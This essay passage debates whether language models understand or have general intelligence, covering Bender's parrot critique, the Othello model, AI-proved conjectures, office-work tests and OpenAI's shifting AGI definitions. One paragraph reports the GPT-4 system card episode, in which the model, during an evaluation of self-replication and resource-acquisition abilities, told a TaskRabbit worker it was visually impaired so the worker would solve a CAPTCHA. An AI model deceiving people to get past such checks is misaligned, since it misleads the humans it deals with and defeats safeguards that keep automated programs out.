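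In her 2026 article, Bender proposes that what people take for reasoning may be the modelling of how word forms are distributed. The Othello network suggests that both explanations can be true. It was trained only to predict the next symbol, and keeping track of the board was a good way to do that. "No model of the world" is therefore wrong as a general statement about systems trained on form. A particular chatbot may still lack a good model of a particular part of the world, and the Manhattan result is a reason not to infer one from fluent answers.

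### The reader and the intent

The artist and critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) has gone through the parrot passage line by line and defends it as a description of what the *text* is grounded in, whatever the model may contain. Salvaggio allows that a model may have a picture of its own closed world, built from the ways people talk. Connecting it to a railway timetable would make it more useful but would change little about meaning, because the state of the train still reaches it as text. This defence works less well for Othello, where altering the internal board altered the output, which shows that the text did depend on an internal model, though a model of a game.

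Salvaggio finds the claim about the reader's state of mind the hardest to accept, because an entire industry adjusts these systems to please an imagined reader. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Yida Chen and colleagues, 2024) also provides direct evidence on this. It used probes to read a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, gender, education and wealth, and found that changing an estimate changed the replies. This shows that the chatbot models who the reader is, but not that it models what the reader believes or wants.

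The claim that language models lack communicative intent has held up best. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" supported it by saying that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. Salvaggio notes the easy rebuttal that much of the internet consists of people sharing their thoughts with others. The reply is that the data preserve the text of those exchanges but not the wish to communicate. None of the experiments above shows that a model has such a wish. Planning to end a line with "rabbit" gives the text a target, which is different from wanting to tell somebody something.

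### Bender against Bubeck

On 25 March 2025 Bender debated Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher best known for arguing in a paper that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of general intelligence. The debate was about whether language models really understand or merely mimic their training data, according to the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025).

Bender argued that understanding language takes context and cues from the speaker as well as words, and repeated that readers supply the meaning. She called it an extraordinary claim that the models understand, and said that anyone making it should provide extraordinary evidence and open the data to inspection. Without that inspection, a test based only on text inputs and outputs may only measure how closely the system models its training data. Her demand is reasonable for a company that keeps its training data secret. The Othello researchers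 could meet it because they had generated the 20 million games themselves and knew which ones they had left out.

Bubeck said that understanding is "in the eye of the beholder". He agreed that benchmarks can't establish it, and thought people have to judge it by questioning a system and seeing how deep it can go. He noted how quickly models had moved from school mathematics towards problems that no person could solve alone. He also suggested that users ask whether a chatbot has helped *them* to understand more. That is a sensible way to decide whether to use one, but it doesn't show that the chatbot understands, since a good textbook would pass the same test. Judging by conversation can also mislead people, as it did ELIZA's users. Bubeck's stronger argument was the mathematics, because a proof is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of its author. He ended by calling language models both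 parrot and spark, and said the balance was shifting.

### Proofs and office work in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, if P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can approximate many optimisation problems even slightly better than a standard method does. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that the proof comes with a certificate for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Aaronson, a computer scientist, also published the first reactions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the standard ones, through a strange recursive construction.

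People were also making progress on the problem. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed to release a milestone result of their own as rumours of the AI proof spread. But from Moshkovitz's description, it is hard to see the AI proof as a rearrangement of their work or anyone else's.

The proof bears most directly on the claim that readers supply the meaning. Lean is immune to the ELIZA effect, so no generous human reader made the argument work. "Haphazardly" fares badly as well, because almost any haphazard string of mathematical symbols would fail the check. Bender has a reply available in the 2021 paper, where she and her co-authors wrote that language models succeed only at tasks "that can be approached by manipulating linguistic form". A formal proof might be the perfect example. But if work that had defeated specialists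 for two decades counts as manipulating form, then this restriction tells people very little about what the models will be unable to do. (The proof also came from a system with far more training than text prediction, so it doesn't strictly test the models that the 2021 paper described.)

Six weeks later the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He had obtained the proof from Anthropic's models in 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson (2026) meant the title *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke, but had to explain it to readers who accused him of demeaning the models. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain and reconstruct the ideas themselves. Bubeck had predicted something similar at the debate.

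Results from ordinary office work are very different. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standard it applies to people. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave the leading models an average of 65 per cent in *We tried to automate Epoch*. A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer ones, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

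Reusing ideas is poor evidence for the 2021 claims, even though it sounds like parroting. Many people who understand their subject reuse ideas, and reuse can produce something new. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how often points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative because it brought in ideas from a distant field.

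The trouble with picking out key findings matters more, because it concerns what a reader needs. Moshkovitz similarly complained that the Unique Games paper cited earlier work without explaining why that work applied, and she called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". These failures are some of the best recent evidence for what Bender and her co-authors wrote about the reader's state of mind, although they point to a poor model of the reader more than to none. When Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra to state two of the properties she needed, it put them together from claims scattered across the paper.

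## Intelligence and OpenAI's talk of AGI

OpenAI describes its goal, artificial general intelligence (AGI), in terms of performance and intelligence rather than understanding. Its 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which OpenAI published seven weeks before Bender's interview came out, instead defines it as AI systems "generally smarter than humans". Economists could in principle check the Charter's definition job by job, but checking the second would require an explanation of "smarter", which OpenAI didn't give. In the same post, the company promised abundance and new scientific knowledge, and said it would treat the risks as existential.

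The definition of AGI has kept changing. Altman's *Three Observations*, from February 2025, calls AGI "a weakly defined term" for roughly a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, which is a lower bar than outperforming people at most work. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows a provision in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. According to documents reported in 2024, the contract used a different test, under which AGI would arrive when OpenAI had systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. The companies later agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration, and in April 2026 they apparently dropped the clause.

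OpenAI still uses the term. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki promised everyone on Earth "a personal AGI" in *Built for broad benefit*, without defining it. When the company launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) connected this to the Charter's definition. But *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that Brockman had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", and that he described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it. The announcement looks premature by the Charter's standard. Epoch AI's office tasks come from a single research group, which is a small sample of the economy, but they were ordinary tasks, and models were still falling short on them in November.

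### Bender's objections

Bender's objection to "artificial general intelligence" starts with the term "artificial intelligence". In her 2026 encyclopedia article, she traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project, where it served as one name for a mixed set of research problems. People now apply it to programs that predict the shapes of proteins, play chess, match photographs of faces and write text. Bender argues that the shared name makes separate, purpose-built systems look like one technology that can learn anything. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2026), she adds that chatbots are harder to criticise because they share the name with protein models, which are useful to biologists.

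She is right about the label, but "purpose-built" is a poor description of a chatbot that translates, writes programs and proves theorems. Her article distinguishes three senses in which researchers call machine learning general. A system may work on data it has not seen, one type of algorithm may suit many datasets, or a program may learn as flexibly as a person does. She considers the last far more problematic than the others. A single trained model that does many jobs doesn't fit neatly into any of these senses. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, described this kind of generality to Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. In his view, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things.

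Her second objection is to "intelligence", and she made it most fully when discussing a March 2023 paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft, who had early access to GPT-4. *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* argued that the model could reasonably count as an early, incomplete AGI. The researchers set it unusual tasks, such as drawing a unicorn with code meant for technical diagrams, and also reported failures, especially at planning. On Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Bender, who said she had not read all 154 pages, objected that the paper lacked construct validity, meaning evidence that a test measures what its users say it measures. For example, she said that whether or not the bar exam identifies good lawyers, nobody had shown that a language model's score on it meant anything.

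That is a sound objection to treating exam scores as measurements of intelligence. It is weaker for tasks people want done for their own sake, since a working program is useful whether or not it shows that its author is intelligent.

Bender also traced the paper's definition of intelligence to a 1994 statement in the Wall Street Journal signed by 52 psychologists. The statement defended IQ tests after the publication of *The Bell Curve* and asserted that average scores differ between racial groups. Bender called this flat-out racism. Her 2026 article describes human intelligence as an ill-defined concept based on race science, and cites work by Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres that traces the pursuit of AGI to ideologies rooted in eugenics. This history is a good reason to distrust any single scale that ranks people. But it doesn't show that GPT-4 failed at the tasks in the paper, and researchers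 can report what a model does without putting it on such a scale.

Bender calls AI a "parlor trick" that has been very effective at attracting investors, and cites worldwide investment of $252.3 billion in 2024. But that figure covers everything sold as AI, so it doesn't show how much investors were drawn by AGI rather than by products people were already using. The Microsoft contract is better evidence for her, because it defined general intelligence by an amount of profit. Even there the incentives were mixed, since Microsoft would have lost its rights if AGI had been declared.

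The term AGI did not begin as a sales pitch. METR, which evaluates AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition from a discussion of international security. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a research goal, told Musser that in those years a person who talked about building thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase" to others. Companies may well exploit an idea that its first supporters sincerely believed in.

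Bender uses Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for talk of danger that doubles as a sales pitch. Her main example on the podcast was GPT-4's system card, OpenAI's description of the model's risks. An outside group, the Alignment Research Center, had examined whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources. In a widely reported episode, the model produced a message telling a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, that it had a vision impairment and needed help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. Bender pointed out that a language model returns one string in response to another. The card did not show what the researchers had typed or when anyone sent the output to the worker. It gave two paragraphs to privacy and did not describe the training data.

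Her reading of the TaskRabbit story is careful, and the card gave too little detail to establish how independently the model had acted. Her charge of criti-hype is weaker. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander took the danger seriously without promoting OpenAI. He compared the company to an oil company that promises to behave well once climate change becomes a crisis. Bender could reply that a warning can help sales whatever its author intends, but an accurate warning can do that too.

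Bender and Hanna developed these arguments in their May 2025 book, *The AI Con*, and in a June essay, "The Myth of AGI", which treats claims about AGI as cover for abandoning the existing social contract. In her January 2026 article, Bender declines to define artificial intelligence and instead describes what people use the idea for, including hiding human labour, avoiding responsibility and centralising power. One of her examples is Diella, a chatbot that Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced in September 2025 as a cabinet minister who would decide public tenders. Bender's objection would apply even if Diella judged tenders well. She argues that if those decisions require judgement, the officials are shirking a duty that voters gave them.

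### The pause letter and the reply

The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months that outsiders could verify. If the laboratories did not act quickly, governments were to impose one. Laboratories and independent experts were to spend the time writing shared safety rules. The letter also called for new regulators, watermarks, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research. One of its questions was whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber and replace them.

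Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied on 31 March that the harms needing attention came from companies already in business. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted regulation that would make companies disclose synthetic media, document their training data and models, and take responsibility for the safety of what they build. They also linked the letter's priorities to longtermism, a view that gives great weight to the far future, and called it a dangerous ideology. A week later, on the podcast, Bender noted that the letter's claim about AI becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" rested on the "Sparks" paper and OpenAI's own technical report, neither of which had been peer reviewed.

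A pause would not have helped OpenAI's contract workers in Kenya, but documentation rules would have served both sides, because a regulator worried about dangerous abilities also needs to know how a company built its model. The two sides disagreed less about regulation than about which harms justified it and whether to describe the software as a mind.

### Inferring intelligence from performance

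*Sparks* was about one model in 2023, and its authors called that model incomplete. In February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in Nature, argued that current language models already have general intelligence. They start from a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Their inference runs roughly like this:

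1. People have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in others by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same kind of evidence should count for machines.
4. Current models supply that evidence, so we should credit them with general intelligence too.

Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first covers basic literacy and conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they judged the actual humans to be human. The second, expert tier requires olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. Chen and colleagues placed the models in the first two tiers, and this autumn's proofs have since given the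 models a claim to the third in mathematics.

In their version of the parrot objection, models only recombine patterns from their training data and so must fail on truly new problems. They answer that all intelligence must extract structure from correlations in data, and they accuse sceptics of retreating after each new success. They also cite models' contributions to new theorems and to hypotheses that experiments later supported. This is a good answer to anyone who predicts failure on new problems, but it doesn't address the 2021 paper's claim that no communicative intent lies behind the text, because a model could solve every problem it received without having any such intent.

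They answer the objection about world models by saying that a system has one if it can predict what would happen under different circumstances. Some fluent systems fail this test, as the Manhattan network did when streets closed.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* collected philosophers' reactions, several of them critical. Daniel Story noted that Chen and colleagues define AGI by human abilities but then dismiss the demand for a body as "an anthropocentric bias". Kenny Easwaran pointed to a passage where they set aside the view that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in people, as too disconnected from most AI discourse. Bender's view is close to that one, and anyone who holds it has no reason to conclude that AI models have general intelligence, however well they perform.

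In her February lecture, eight days after the comment appeared, Bender raised a different objection, listing the comment as a new case of people appropriating the experiences of disabled people to assert the humanity of AI. She was presumably referring to its use of Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, to show that intelligence does not require motor abilities. Her earlier example was a 2021 essay in which Agüera y Arcas compared language models to Deafblind people. Bender argues that such analogies dehumanise people by likening them, because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human.

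It's a serious moral objection to the example, but the inference doesn't depend on Hawking, since Chen and colleagues also imagine an alien who communicates only by radio. Will Conner pointed out a logical weakness in the Hawking example in the Daily Nous discussion. Hawking had a body and acted on his own initiative, so his case is weak evidence about a system that lacks both a body and initiative.

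The philosopher Tim Maudlin attacked the inference itself. He argued that a large enough look-up table could in principle answer any typed message, and nobody would call the table intelligent. With a vocabulary of 50,000 items, a table covering every message of 20 items would need 50,000²⁰ entries, or about 10⁹⁴, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin grants that the table could not be built in practice and says his point is conceptual. His argument does show that good answers don't *define* intelligence. It is much weaker against an inference about machines that exist, since none of them could be such a table. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system can be smaller, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he needs to show.

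He is more persuasive about background knowledge. Shoppers can usually recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look more carefully if they know someone has been making convincing imitations. Likewise, a reader who knows that engineers trained a program on human text has reason to ask for more evidence than good conversation. That reason weakens as the program solves problems whose answers nobody had written down.

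Alfredo Vannacci (2026) makes a related argument in *AI and the human mind*, published in Nature. He says that Chen and colleagues wrongly treat people and models as comparable black boxes. In his view, nobody fully knows how human minds produce behaviour, and intelligence is the only available explanation for it. Engineers do know that language models work by statistical prediction, which he considers enough to explain their output. To establish AGI, he would want behaviour that this mechanism alone could not explain.

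No machine could meet this demand, because everything a computer does follows from its mechanism. If neuroscientists one day fully explained human speech, the same rule would seem to make people unintelligent too. "Prediction" describes what engineers trained the system to do, but it describes little of what the system learned in the process, as the Othello network showed. Leon Bergen, a co-author of the comment, says that people have built capable systems without understanding why they succeeded.

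### Capability without understanding

Many researchers define AGI in a way that doesn't depend on whether a system understands. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed judging systems by what they can do rather than how they do it, and wrote that reaching AGI would not imply that a system thinks or understands as people do. Similarly, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned about the risk from machines that make high-quality decisions in pursuit of the wrong objective, whether or not they are conscious.

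This answers one part of Bender's case. If AGI is defined by performance, showing that a chatbot has no communicative intent does not show that AGI is impossible, or that a capable system is safe. Her own work supports this. The false accusation against Jonathan Turley did harm without any understanding behind it, and her 2026 article approvingly quotes the cyberneticist Stafford Beer: "the purpose of a system is what it does". Anyone who applies that rule to present harms should also apply it to future ones.

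Her objection about testing also applies to the new definition. A footnote in the same article argues that companies extrapolate from finite benchmarks to broad "capabilities" without a theory of how the system produces its results. Defining AGI by performance makes that problem more important, because somebody has to choose the tasks, decide what counts as doing them well and find out whether success on the test carries over to the job. The Charter doesn't settle any of this, which helps explain how Brockman could announce an AGI era without formally declaring AGI. Good performance also doesn't determine who should answer for a decision. If Diella chose contractors better than any official, Albanians who lost a tender would still need a person to complain to.
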